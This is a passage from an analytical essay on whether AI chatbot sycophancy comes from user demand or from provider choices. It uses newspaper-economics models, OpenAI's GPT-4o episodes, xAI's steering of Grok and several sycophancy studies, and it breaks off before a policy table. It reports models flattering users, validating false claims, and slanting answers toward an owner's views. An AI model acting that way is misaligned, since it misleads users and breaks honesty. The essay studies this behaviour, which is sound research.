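The company soon moved away from this position. In October Turley told staff that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who described the message to the Times. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company began letting customers choose personalities such as "friendly" or "candid".

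The sequence suggests that a provider can move away from what keeps users coming back, but that competition limits how far and for how long. Similarly, in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of newspapers, an owner's views matter most where following them loses the least profit. OpenAI has not published the internal figures that would show how much usage it gave up.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. It had restored GPT-4o, it said, because some subscribers needed time to adapt their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now set the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Fortune (2026) describes the people who still campaigned for GPT-4o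 as a small group.

The 0.1% figure is useful because it counts people who used GPT-4o rather than posts about it, but it understates how many people liked the model. Only paying users could select it. If OpenAI counted everybody and one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. GPT-4o was also no longer the default, so they had to pick it from a menu, and OpenAI had made it less attractive by switching emotional conversations to another model. Even allowing generously for all this, most paying users evidently did not care enough about GPT-4o to keep choosing it.

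People who left GPT-4o may still have cared about agreement. OpenAI had meanwhile made its newer models warmer, so they may have switched because those models offered much of what they liked. The newer models did not last long either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for ChatGPT subscribers but not for the far larger number of free users. A provider that responds to demand may respond mostly to paying users, just as Fox News may have had reason to please a small audience that cable companies would pay for.

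### Policies against sycophancy

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the April update. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them" (quoted in Fortune). But the company had no release test for sycophancy, so the rule had little force. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. What a company measures before a release, and what result would stop that release, is therefore better evidence of its priorities than its stated principles are.

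After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour or personality even when A/B tests look good, the opposite of what it had decided in April. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI's January 2026 announcement put more emphasis on choice. The company said it was working to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and wanted to treat adults like adults. Controls for warmth give users more say over at least the tone of social sycophancy. They do not necessarily affect substantive sycophancy, because a chatbot can leave out arguments against the user's plan whether its tone is cool or friendly. The provider still sets the default, which many people never change.

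### A comparison of 102 models

Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models besides the two in their experiment, which gives a broader view of how much providers differ than the history of one company does. The models came from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Among them were the models behind the leading consumer chatbots in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

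Each model received the same system prompt and the same 60 opening messages. Each of the experiment's 30 decisions appeared in two messages, one from a user leaning each way. Another model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. Pairing the messages this way kept a model from scoring as sycophantic merely because the users in the test tended to be right.

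All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and on average each also agreed with users and flattered them. None was as sycophantic as the chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann had deliberately made more sycophantic, so companies could supply more agreement than they do. The first few models, from before 2024, were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 the share of supporting arguments has changed by a statistically insignificant −0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.766). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 1.6 points a year in either direction, so the data rule out a rapid rise in sycophancy but not a slow one.

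The models may differ more than this comparison suggests. In about 27% of cases the rater found no arguments on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann recorded these as 50% supporting arguments, which pulls every model's score toward 50%. A model with 66% supporting arguments in the replies that contained any would score about 62% overall. The shared system prompt also removed one source of difference between companies' products, since each company writes its own instructions for its app. Klem and Peters found that four chatbots ranked differently through developer access than in their apps.

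How much models differ also depends on the subject. The cases above were mostly economic decisions. In Cheng and colleagues' two-sided test of Reddit quarrels, the share of cases in which a model cleared both parties ranged from 15% to 68%. Companies' models thus seem to share the same direction of sycophancy in every area, but a similar amount of it only in some.

### Why similar models do not reveal a common cause

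Conlon and Schwardmann note that their results fit the idea that companies already match the level of agreement users prefer. Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher whom LaMontagne quotes, also thinks AI companies are responding to consumer demand. If people around the world like roughly the same amount of agreement, companies competing for them should arrive at similar products. A stable preference would also explain why sycophancy has not risen since 2024.

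If standard training methods tend to make models agreeable, companies that use them will produce similarly agreeable models, whatever their users want and whether or not the companies know it. Providers put their models through much the same stages of training and use much of the same public text. Yang and colleagues found that three small open models from different developers had already acquired most of their sycophancy by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

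Companies can also become alike by copying. A newcomer may imitate a chatbot's style because it is popular, or train on a rival model's answers and pick up its habits along with its knowledge. If so, the similarity among 17 companies may come from the decisions of one or two leading providers, and it doesn't amount to 17 separate pieces of evidence. Those decisions could have resulted from users' tastes or an accident of training.

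Gentzkow and Shapiro could separate the effect of readers' tastes from other influences because readers' politics differ from city to city, and newspapers differed accordingly. The large chatbot companies each sell one product to much the same public everywhere. With so little variation in demand or in the product, the data offer little evidence of whether one affects the other. The comparison of 102 models is therefore good evidence that sycophancy is widespread and that no company in the sample has found it worthwhile to eliminate it, but it doesn't show what causes it.

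### Grok and its owner's views

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI and offered on Musk's platform X, is the chatbot that most resembles a newspaper with an opinionated owner. According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

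The New York Times tested whether such changes formed a pattern. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used developer access to ask Grok 41 political questions from a survey organisation, each time adding one of the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 2025 prompt, Grok declined to choose. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" on this subject and promised a correction. With the 6 July prompt, which told Grok to be "politically incorrect", it named the left.

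By 11 July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to the Times's report, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). With a few lines of instructions, an owner can evidently influence a model but not control it precisely.

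The Times also tested a version of Grok without these instructions, which xAI sells to businesses. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The two versions differ mainly in their instructions from xAI, so this comparison comes close to isolating a supply effect.

The reason for the decision is less certain. Musk's complaint in June followed one from a user on X who thought Grok was too progressive, and The Decoder suggests that xAI tailored the public version to X's audience. If that audience leans right, moving Grok to the right could be good business, much as MSNBC's move to the left was. The best evidence that Musk's own views drove the changes is that several of them followed his public complaints within days or weeks, too quickly for a shift in the audience's tastes to explain them.

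xAI describes its aims for Grok as political neutrality and truth-seeking, and it has offered separate explanations for the worst incidents. In May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in its public answers, the company blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without permission. In July Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a code update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. These may well have been mistakes, since the company had little to gain from either. The explanations do not cover the other changes, some of which Musk had announced in advance.

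An owner's views can also influence a chatbot's answers without an instruction. SpaceDaily reports that when a tester asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, the model first looked up Musk's posts on the conflict. It did so only for certain questions. The Decoder found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to consult Musk's views, and cites Willison's suggestion that the model had connected its maker, xAI, with Musk, who owns xAI. xAI said it had since stopped the behaviour.

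Steering a chatbot this way is much easier than steering a newspaper, whose owner has to persuade or replace editors and reporters to change its coverage. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change its answers. That also makes reversals easy, and xAI changed Grok's political instructions several times in the first half of July 2025.

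### How an owner's view can reduce agreement

Steering a chatbot toward its owner's view and adapting it to each user pull answers in different directions unless the two happen to agree. To see how they interact, place opinions on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and suppose that an answer is a weighted average,

*answer* = *w*₁ × *evidence* + *w*₂ × *user* + *w*₃ × *owner*,

with weights that add up to 1. Let the evidence point to 0 and the owner stand at 0.5, and consider two users at −0.8 and 0.8.

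| Weights on evidence, user and owner | Answer to the left-wing user | Answer to the right-wing user | Difference between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The first chatbot is sycophantic and has no slant. In the second, the owner's view replaces some of the evidence. The second chatbot agrees less with the left-wing user, giving an answer 0.68 away from that user's view instead of 0.48. Its answer to the right-wing user is only 0.28 away from that user's view. The second chatbot still adapts to its users as much as the first does, because the difference between its two answers is the same.

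The third chatbot gives its owner's view instead of the user's, so both users receive the same answer. Even the right-wing user, whom the owner largely agrees with, gets less agreement than from the first chatbot (a distance of 0.60). A company that insists on its own view must therefore be less sycophantic, at least toward users who disagree with it and possibly toward everyone.

The Times's test cannot show which of these happened to Grok. A reporter who asks a question without revealing an opinion is like a user at 0, and the second and third chatbots both give that user an answer of 0.20. Grok's shift to the right is therefore consistent with either unchanged sycophancy or no sycophancy.

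## Research designs that could separate the two causes in chatbots

Gentzkow and Shapiro's equation for newspapers needs one change before it fits chatbots. A newspaper has the same slant for all its readers, but a provider can show different amounts of agreement to different users. For provider *p* and user group *g*, the equation becomes

*agreement*(*p*, *g*) = *ρ*₀ + *ρ*₁ × *preferred*(*g*) + *effect*(*p*).

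Here *preferred* is the group's preferred level, and *effect* is how much more or less agreeable one provider's chatbot is than the others toward every group. A provider that exactly matched each group's preferred level would have *ρ*₀ = 0, *ρ*₁ = 1 and an effect of 0.

The following numbers are invented. Three groups have preferred levels of 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, *ρ*₀ is 20 and *ρ*₁ is 0.5. Three providers have effects of −5, 0 and +5.

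| Group's preferred level | Provider A (−5) | Provider B (0) | Provider C (+5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| 60 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| 80 | 55 | 60 | 65 |

The groups receive 40, 50 and 60 on average, a variance of 66.7. The providers' averages are 45, 50 and 55, a variance of 16.7. Groups therefore explain 80% of the total variance and providers 20%.

These shares do not show that demand causes most of the sycophancy. Suppose every provider now adds 20 points, perhaps because they all copy one popular chatbot. All nine numbers rise by 20, but the differences between them stay the same, so the shares are still 80% and 20%. Average agreement rises from 50 to 70, which takes it from 10 points below the average preferred level to 10 points above it, entirely because of what the providers did.

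The shares also depend on how much the groups differ. If the preferred levels were 55, 60 and 65, the groups would receive 47.5, 50 and 52.5 on average. The shares would then be reversed, with 20% for groups and 80% for providers, even though the providers' rule had not changed. Estimates of *ρ*₀, *ρ*₁ and the provider effects are therefore more useful than the shares.

### Obstacles that newspapers did not pose

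Gentzkow and Shapiro had hundreds of newspapers to compare, but there are only a few large chatbot providers. With five providers whose effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the variance of those effects runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. Testing more models from each company helps little, because a company's models share data, methods and managers. The estimates also depend on the measure of sycophancy. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini's rank reversed from one benchmark to another.

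Each large provider also offers much the same models everywhere, so most of the variation between users arises within conversations, as the model responds to information about the user. Training may have produced that response without any manager choosing it.

Using a chatbot may change how much agreement people want. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot changed how people approached their closest relationships, so it could plausibly also change what they want from a chatbot. Suppose a user initially prefers an agreement level of 50, the provider supplies 70, and each month the user's preference moves a fifth of the remaining distance toward 70. After a year, the user prefers 68.6. A researcher who began studying the user then would find that the product closely matched the user's taste and might credit demand, although the provider's decision came first.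 Studying new users would reduce this problem. So would using an instrument that predates chatbots, just as church attendance in earlier decades predated the newspapers of 2005.

Finally, the equation adds the two causes, but in preference training they multiply, so an effect measured with one group of raters may not hold for another.

Several research designs get around some of these obstacles, each at the price of an assumption.

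| Design | What varies | What it can reveal | What researchers must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, different users | What the model knows about the user | How far agreement follows the user (*ρ*₁) | The information reflects the user's tastes |
| The same users, different models | The model or its instructions | Users' preferred level, and the effect of a provider's decision | The versions differ only in agreement |
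| A change in business model | How the provider earns money | The effect of the provider's aims | The products would otherwise have changed alike |
| Retraining | The raters or the strength of optimisation | How tastes and training combine | Small models behave like commercial ones |
| Revealing the truth before or after a rating | What users know about accuracy | Whether users like agreement or mistake it for accuracy | Learning the truth leaves the taste for agreement unchanged |

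### One model with different users

Differences between providers cannot explain why the same model treats two users differently. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree. They changed only a line in which the asker stated an identity, then checked whether the model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

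| Stated identity | Share of questions with answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Across the six models, results for users with the same stated identity differed by at most 29 points, while changing the identity from progressive to conservative shifted every model's results by at least 42 points. In the adapted equation, the groups would account for most of the variance here.

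That doesn't measure demand, because nobody asked whether conservatives want a chatbot to give them conservative answers. The models may have learned from their training text which opinions tend to go with which identity. They may also have misread the line beginning "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative.

*AI Pandering* (2026) avoids that last problem. Its simulated users talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and revealed their politics only indirectly. The chatbots still moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) describes a study in which all 21 models shifted their language toward the user's leaning.

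Leaving out the user's identity does not give a neutral baseline either. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models which answer an unidentified person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive. Most identified the unidentified person as a researcher or pollster. Even when reporters give no opinion, as in the New York Times's test of Grok, the answers may include some agreement with an assumed user.

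Personal details unrelated to the question can also change how a model answers. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, wrote 500 user profiles from randomly chosen ages, education levels, personality traits and similar details. Nine models answered questions with and without a profile, and another model judged which answer showed more of each behaviour being studied. If profiles made no difference, the answer with a profile would score higher half the time.

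| Behaviour | Personal advice | Reddit quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The profiles made answers gentler in both settings. But in personal advice, they also made models much more likely to question how the user had described the problem. In debates, the models became more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl think a model acts as an adviser in some conversations and as a peer in others, and that personal details strengthen whichever role it has taken. Whatever the reason, one value of *ρ*₁ cannot describe both social and substantive sycophancy.

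One of their results is closer to evidence about demand. In debates, profiles of people who seemed to prefer validation had about 1.8 times the odds of getting the more open answer. The models were apparently responding to an inferred preference, but it was inferred from invented personality traits, and real people with those traits may want something else.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. A short profile of the supposed sender, placed just before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so adding just any profile was not enough to cause the increase. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

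Some of the messages also signalled how willing the sender was to hear disagreement. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the least open senders and 14.0% of the most open ones. This gap of about 20 points may be the best available evidence that models agree more with people who seem to want agreement. But the models differed from each other by more, from almost 0% to 48%. In Törnberg and Schimmel's data, users made more difference than models, which again shows how much the shares depend on the groups compared and the measure used.

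Most of this work uses invented users, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 real users. Giving a model the kind of profile a chatbot's memory might store about a user produced the largest increases in agreement, up to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the increase was not a response to anyone's tastes.

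Researchers can also vary the user's behavior by having the same user object to an answer. In *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?*, Rozado (2025) simulated 2,400 conversations about everyday topics such as travel and relationships, in which the user challenged the model's first answer. Flattery appeared in about 10% of some models' replies and more than half of others'. When users claimed something absurd, such as that 5G controls minds, 3% to 20% of replies still offered some validation.

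Rozado's experiment can't support the conclusion that commercial pressure to please users causes the flattery. Rozado drew that conclusion partly because newer models such as GPT-4.1 flattered more than older ones such as GPT-3.5, but newer models also differ from older ones in many ways besides how hard their makers tried to please people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models, flattery showed no significant trend after 2024. Rozado's experiment also had no comparison group of users who accepted the first answer, so it doesn't show how much flattery the objection caused.

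### The same users with different models

When a provider replaces one model with another overnight, users' tastes stay the same while the product changes. Any change in sycophancy then comes from the provider's decisions or its training, and users' reactions help show what they prefer. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o was one such change, but the new model differed in many other ways, and most of the public evidence came from people who cared enough to protest.

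A better study would use the method that Martin and McCrain applied to Sinclair's stations. When a provider replaces its model with a less agreeable one, the study would compare the change in use among people who had mainly discussed personal problems with the change among people who had mainly written code. Both groups get the same new model, but agreement matters more to the first. If the first group's use falls by 6% and the programmers' use falls by 2%, the difference of 4 percentage points may be due to the loss of agreement. The comparison fails if the new model is also better at code, as new models often are.

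Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to versions of one model that differ only in their instructions. Most such experiments have compared the model's current level of agreement with either a higher or a lower level. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compares it with both. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants discussed policy questions or got feedback on emails they had written. They used GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with instructions to be objective, or with one of two sets of instructions to be sycophantic.

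| Version | Agrees with the user's stated view | Accuracy when the user keeps objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions were rated no better than the ordinary one. The final emails were of similar quality in every group, so worse emails don't explain the objective version's lower ratings.

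These results fit the idea that chatbots already supply roughly the agreement people like. If a version's appeal falls with the square of its distance from the preferred level of agreement, a preference for 71.7% over 54.8% puts that level above about 63%. The upper limit is less certain because each version had only about 50 users in each study, so a difference of half a standard deviation could easily go undetected. The objective version was also told to point out problems in the user's reasoning, so people may have disliked the criticism rather than the lack of agreement.

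To separate tone from content, researchers would have to vary them independently. LaMontagne describes an MIT project that is doing this, with one setting for how far the answer moves toward the user's belief and another for flattery and reassurance. The researchers also ask people how much sycophancy they notice.

How people express their preference also matters. Ratings from separate groups give only an average, while individual choices can also show how many people want more agreement and how many want less. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, each person tried three versions before picking one, and the order made no detectable difference.

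None of these experiments compares providers. Conlon and Schwardmann's design, which randomly combined two sets of instructions with two OpenAI models, could be extended to models from several companies, with the models' names hidden and each model instructed to show three or four levels of agreement. Researchers could then estimate the level of agreement people prefer for each model and compare it with the level in the company's own app. If people preferred the same level whichever model they used, but the apps supplied different levels, the difference would have to come from the companies.

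### Changes in how a provider earns money

A chatbot provider funded by subscriptions needs users to renew every month, while one funded by advertising earns more when users spend more time in the app. If validation keeps conversations going but does little for renewals, a switch from subscriptions to advertising would give the provider a reason to supply more of it, even though users' tastes have not changed.

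Suppose a provider puts advertisements in its free version and keeps its paid version free of them. Researchers could send the same paired questions to both versions every week, with one user leaning each way. If the share of supporting arguments went from 62% to 68% in the free version and from 62% to 64% in the paid one, the estimated effect of advertising would be

(68 − 62) − (64 − 62) = 4 percentage points.

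Outsiders could do this without the company's help if they started before the change. They would need to use the consumer apps, because developer access would miss any new instructions the company wrote for the app.

The estimate would be too low if the provider used the same model for both versions, because training that made the free version more agreeable would change the paid one too. It would be too high if the provider introduced advertising during a general push for growth that focused on free users. Comparing several companies that adopt advertising at different times would help with both problems, but there are few companies to compare.

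There seems to be no published study of this kind for chatbots, and evidence from television suggests that the result would be hard to predict. Sinclair and Nexstar both sold more advertising after buying stations, but one cut local coverage and the other increased it.

Such a study would also need to use the word "demand" carefully. Users choose both whether to renew and how much time to spend, and a person might renew for accurate answers but spend the most time on flattering ones. A change in business model would then alter which of these choices the provider tries to encourage. Under the definitions used here, that is a supply effect, because the user's tastes have not changed.

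### Retraining with different raters

The most direct way to study training is to repeat it with one thing changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model repeatedly, changing only the AI judge's instructions. For each of the 20 values they had picked as likely to encourage agreement, the version rewarded for the value was more sycophantic than the version rewarded for its opposite. The largest difference was 6.0 percentage points, for supportiveness.

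They also measured the average difference as training went on.

| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

The judges' instructions stayed the same throughout, so the growth came from further optimisation. This experiment supports the claim that the two causes multiply. The growth showed no sign of levelling off by step 1,000, but the study covers only one small model and one training method.

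The same experiment with human raters would show more about taste. Paid raters and ordinary users would judge the same pairs of answers, and researchers would train one model on each group's judgements, repeating the training at two or three strengths. Existing datasets can't replace this experiment because they differ in their questions and instructions as well as their raters. For example, when more was at stake in the user's claim, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among HH-RLHF crowdworkers. Either the raters or the questions could explain the difference.

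Retraining a chatbot can show how a given set of ratings affects its behaviour, but not why the provider chose those raters or that degree of optimisation.

### Liking agreement or mistaking it for accuracy

The experiment that Caprini and colleagues registered in May 2026 addresses a different question, whether people prefer agreeable answers because they like agreement or because they believe those answers are more accurate.

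The researchers planned to recruit 800 American adults and ask each 40 multiple-choice questions. On 30 of the questions, participants would answer, see an AI's answer, say how likely they thought it was to be correct, and rate it from 0 to 5 stars, for a total of 24,000 ratings. Participants would be rewarded for answering correctly and reporting their beliefs honestly. To give the ratings consequences too, the researchers adapted a method from studies of hiring, in which employers rate invented CVs and then receive real candidates who match their ratings. Here, participants would rate each answer by how much they would like an AI assistant to give them that kind of answer.

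The researchers would divide participants at random into eight groups of 100, using every combination of three conditions:

- the questions are about English and mathematics, or about facts on social groups that people often get wrong for political reasons
- participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's answer, or only afterwards
- the AI agrees with participants' mistakes often, or less often

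The AI's answers are written in advance and chosen at random with the following probabilities.

| Participant's own answer | AI agrees | AI gives the correct answer instead | AI gives a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | not possible | 25% |
| Wrong, high-agreement group | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Wrong, low-agreement group | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The AI is therefore about equally accurate in both groups, although it agrees much more often in one. The researchers also randomly pair the answers with ten styles of explanation, so that agreeable answers don't sound more convincing than others.

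An invented formula shows how the timing separates the two motives. Suppose a participant's rating in stars is

4 × *belief* + 0.5 × *agrees*,

where *belief* is the probability that the participant gives to the AI being correct, and *agrees* is 1 if it agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Take two wrong answers. Before learning the truth, the participant gives the agreeing answer a 70% chance of being correct and the other one a 40% chance. The ratings are 3.3 and 1.6 stars, a difference of 1.7. Once the participant knows that both are wrong, *belief* is zero for each, and the ratings are 0.5 and 0. The remaining half a star is a liking for agreement, and the other 1.2 stars came from mistaking agreement for accuracy.

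Companies' raters give their ratings before they know the truth. If most of the preference for agreement disappears once people learn the truth, training on such ratings gives people something they would not choose if they were better informed.

When the AI is correct, it agrees only with participants who were right, so a higher rating for agreement could reflect the pleasure of having been right. The best comparison avoids this problem by using only questions that the participant got wrong. It compares ratings of a wrong AI answer that repeats the participant's mistake with ratings of one that makes a different mistake. Even then, learning the truth may do more than change participants' beliefs, since they might resent an AI that shared their error or find the shared error comforting.

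The registration gives the smallest effect in a pilot as 0.62 standard deviations but omits its direction. The main experiment could detect a difference of 0.14. Data collection was due in early May 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

*Flattering to Deceive*, an earlier and smaller experiment, used a similar idea. It compared people using standard ChatGPT with people using a customised version. Half of each group learned the correct answers after the first part of the task, and everyone could then choose whether to keep using the model. That choice is closer to real demand than a star rating is, because it has consequences for the task.

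Caprini and colleagues also plan to study supply by estimating how sycophantic leading models are, and whether giving a model a user's demographic details and past conversations brings its answers closer to what that user likes. The adapted equation would then have both the preferred levels and the amounts supplied. But the questions all have correct answers, so the results would provide little evidence about quarrels and other personal problems, where users may most want agreement.

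### What only companies know

Outsiders can ask a model any question, but they can't see how people's use of a chatbot changes over months when it starts agreeing with them more or less often. They also don't know what instructions a company gave its raters or how heavily it weighted each training signal. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers LaMontagne interviewed, says there is little transparency about how developers adjust sycophancy.

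An Anthropic analysis quoted by Willison found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance about spirituality, and in 25% of those about relationships. These rates don't separate the two causes, because people may press harder for agreement on spiritual questions or Claude may give in more easily. Anthropic could find out by giving the same user messages to several versions of Claude. Outside researchers can't do this without access to the conversations.

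For the supply side, the most valuable records would be of the versions a company tested and rejected. Suppose a company could release a version that brings back 50.0% of users each day, or one that brings back 50.5% but gives 10 points more agreement. If it picks the second, it evidently considers the extra half point of daily use worth the extra agreement. A few dozen such decisions would show how the company weighs use against sycophancy.

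The most informative study would be a long randomised trial inside a company. For at least several months, the company would give users versions of one model that differ only in how much they agree with the user, and record who keeps using and paying for it. To avoid exposing people to more sycophancy, it could test only the current level of agreement and several lower levels. Half of the users would also see a short note after some answers that lists the main arguments the answer left out.

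If use peaked below the current level, the company would have been supplying more agreement than its users reward. Its next decision would help to show why, since a company that had overshot by accident would probably lower the level, while one that kept it would probably have some other aim. If use peaked at the current level, demand would be a good explanation unless the notes moved the peak down, in which case part of the demand would come from people who did not realise what they were missing. Separate results for different groups of users would give an estimate of *ρ*₁, and running the same trial at several companies would give the provider effects.

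Only a provider could run such a trial at the necessary size. If about half of users return, detecting a difference of half a percentage point with 80% probability requires roughly 160,000 people per version. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 10,000 conversations, and their estimate of whether people wanted the same chatbot again had a margin of error of 1.6 points. They report that ChatGPT has a billion users a week.

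## What each cause implies for policy

American limits on media ownership rest on the belief that many owners produce many viewpoints. In a 1945 antitrust case against the Associated Press, a news agency, the Supreme Court held that public welfare depends on news "from diverse and antagonistic sources". Congress has also subsidised newspapers directly. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2014) recounts that under a 1792 law, mailing a newspaper 450 miles cost 1.5 cents, while mailing a four-page letter of the same size cost a dollar.

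Gentzkow and Shapiro earlier found that owners explain only about 4% of the variation in newspaper slant, which weakened the reasoning behind ownership limits. The limits could still be useful, because separate owners also compete with each other. The study could provide little evidence about competition, since most modern papers have no local rival.

### Competition among newspapers in 1924

In 1924 hundreds of American cities had more than one daily newspaper, and most papers had at some point declared themselves Republican or Democratic. Gentzkow and colleagues used these declarations to measure slant. They collected data on 1,338 papers in a sample of 1,910 cities, some of which had no daily paper. They also collected data on how many copies 670 papers sold in each of 12,188 towns.

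Readers preferred papers that shared their politics. Where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher, Republican papers sold 10% more relative to Democratic ones. Readers also treated two papers of the same party as closer substitutes than two papers of different parties. When a town with one paper from each party gained a second Republican paper, the existing Republican paper's circulation fell by 4% relative to the Democratic paper's.

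A new newspaper therefore had one reason to join the majority's party and another to differ from its rivals. Advertising strengthened the reason to differ, because newspapers of the same party shared more readers, and advertisers paid about $13.47 a year for a reader they could reach through only one newspaper but an estimated $7.44 for a reader of several. Among cities with the same vote share, each existing Republican newspaper reduced a new one's chance of being Republican by 15 percentage points.

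That figure could understate the incentive to differ, because aspects of local politics that the vote doesn't capture push all of a city's papers in the same direction. To correct for this, the economists looked at pairs of cities close enough to share political leanings but too far apart for their papers to compete. They assumed that the aspects the vote doesn't capture were as similar within these pairs as the vote itself.

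In their simulations, 143 cities had newspapers from both parties. That number would have been 68 if newspapers had ignored their competitors when choosing a party, and 211 if they had ignored local politics. Competition thus roughly doubled the number of cities with both viewpoints, while catering to the majority reduced it by about a third.

The number would have been 110 without the unexplained differences between newspapers. The 2011 draft of *Competition and Ideological Diversity* suggests that these differences may partly reflect owners' preferences, so variety among owners may also have contributed, though less than competition did.

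Gentzkow and colleagues then simulated several policies. Total benefit in the table is the combined yearly gain to readers, newspapers and advertisers, minus the cost of any subsidy.

| Policy | Cities with several papers | Cities with papers from both parties | Households reading both sides | Total benefit per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 256 | 143 | 2.9% | $4.24 |
| Papers may agree on subscription prices | 290 | 157 | 2.1% | $3.69 |
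| Papers may agree on advertising rates | 400 | 225 | 5.2% | $4.90 |
| Papers may agree on both | 415 | 238 | 3.9% | $4.29 |
| One owner controls all papers in a city | 126 | 62 | 1.1% | $3.49 |
| Subsidy of about $4 a year per copy | 1,253 | 704 | 13.3% | $6.05 |

Giving one owner control of each city's papers cut the number of cities with both viewpoints by more than half, mostly because that owner would open fewer papers. Limits on ownership can therefore protect variety even if owners' opinions hardly affect the news. The size of the effect depends partly on the assumption that a single owner gives all its papers the same leaning. Without that assumption, the owner would have more reason to make its papers differ so that they didn't take readers from each other.

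Price-fixing that raised advertising rates made each reader more valuable, so papers lowered their subscription prices and more papers opened, but price-fixing that raised subscription prices drove readers away. The effect of competition policy on an AI company could likewise depend on whether the company earns its money from subscribers or advertisers.

The rest of the lesson is harder to apply to chatbots. A rival newspaper can win readers who dislike the first paper's slant, but a chatbot can agree with users on both sides. People also don't necessarily encounter more viewpoints when more are available. In the simulations, 22% of households lived in a city with papers from both parties, but only 2.9% read both.

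### Matching remedies to causes

Whether a reduction in sycophancy helps users depends on why it exists. Suppose that a user's loss is

0.01 × (*agreement* − *best*)²,

where *best* is the level of agreement that the user would choose if well informed. The current level is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a regulator considers lowering it to 50. The table shows the result under each explanation, with invented numbers.

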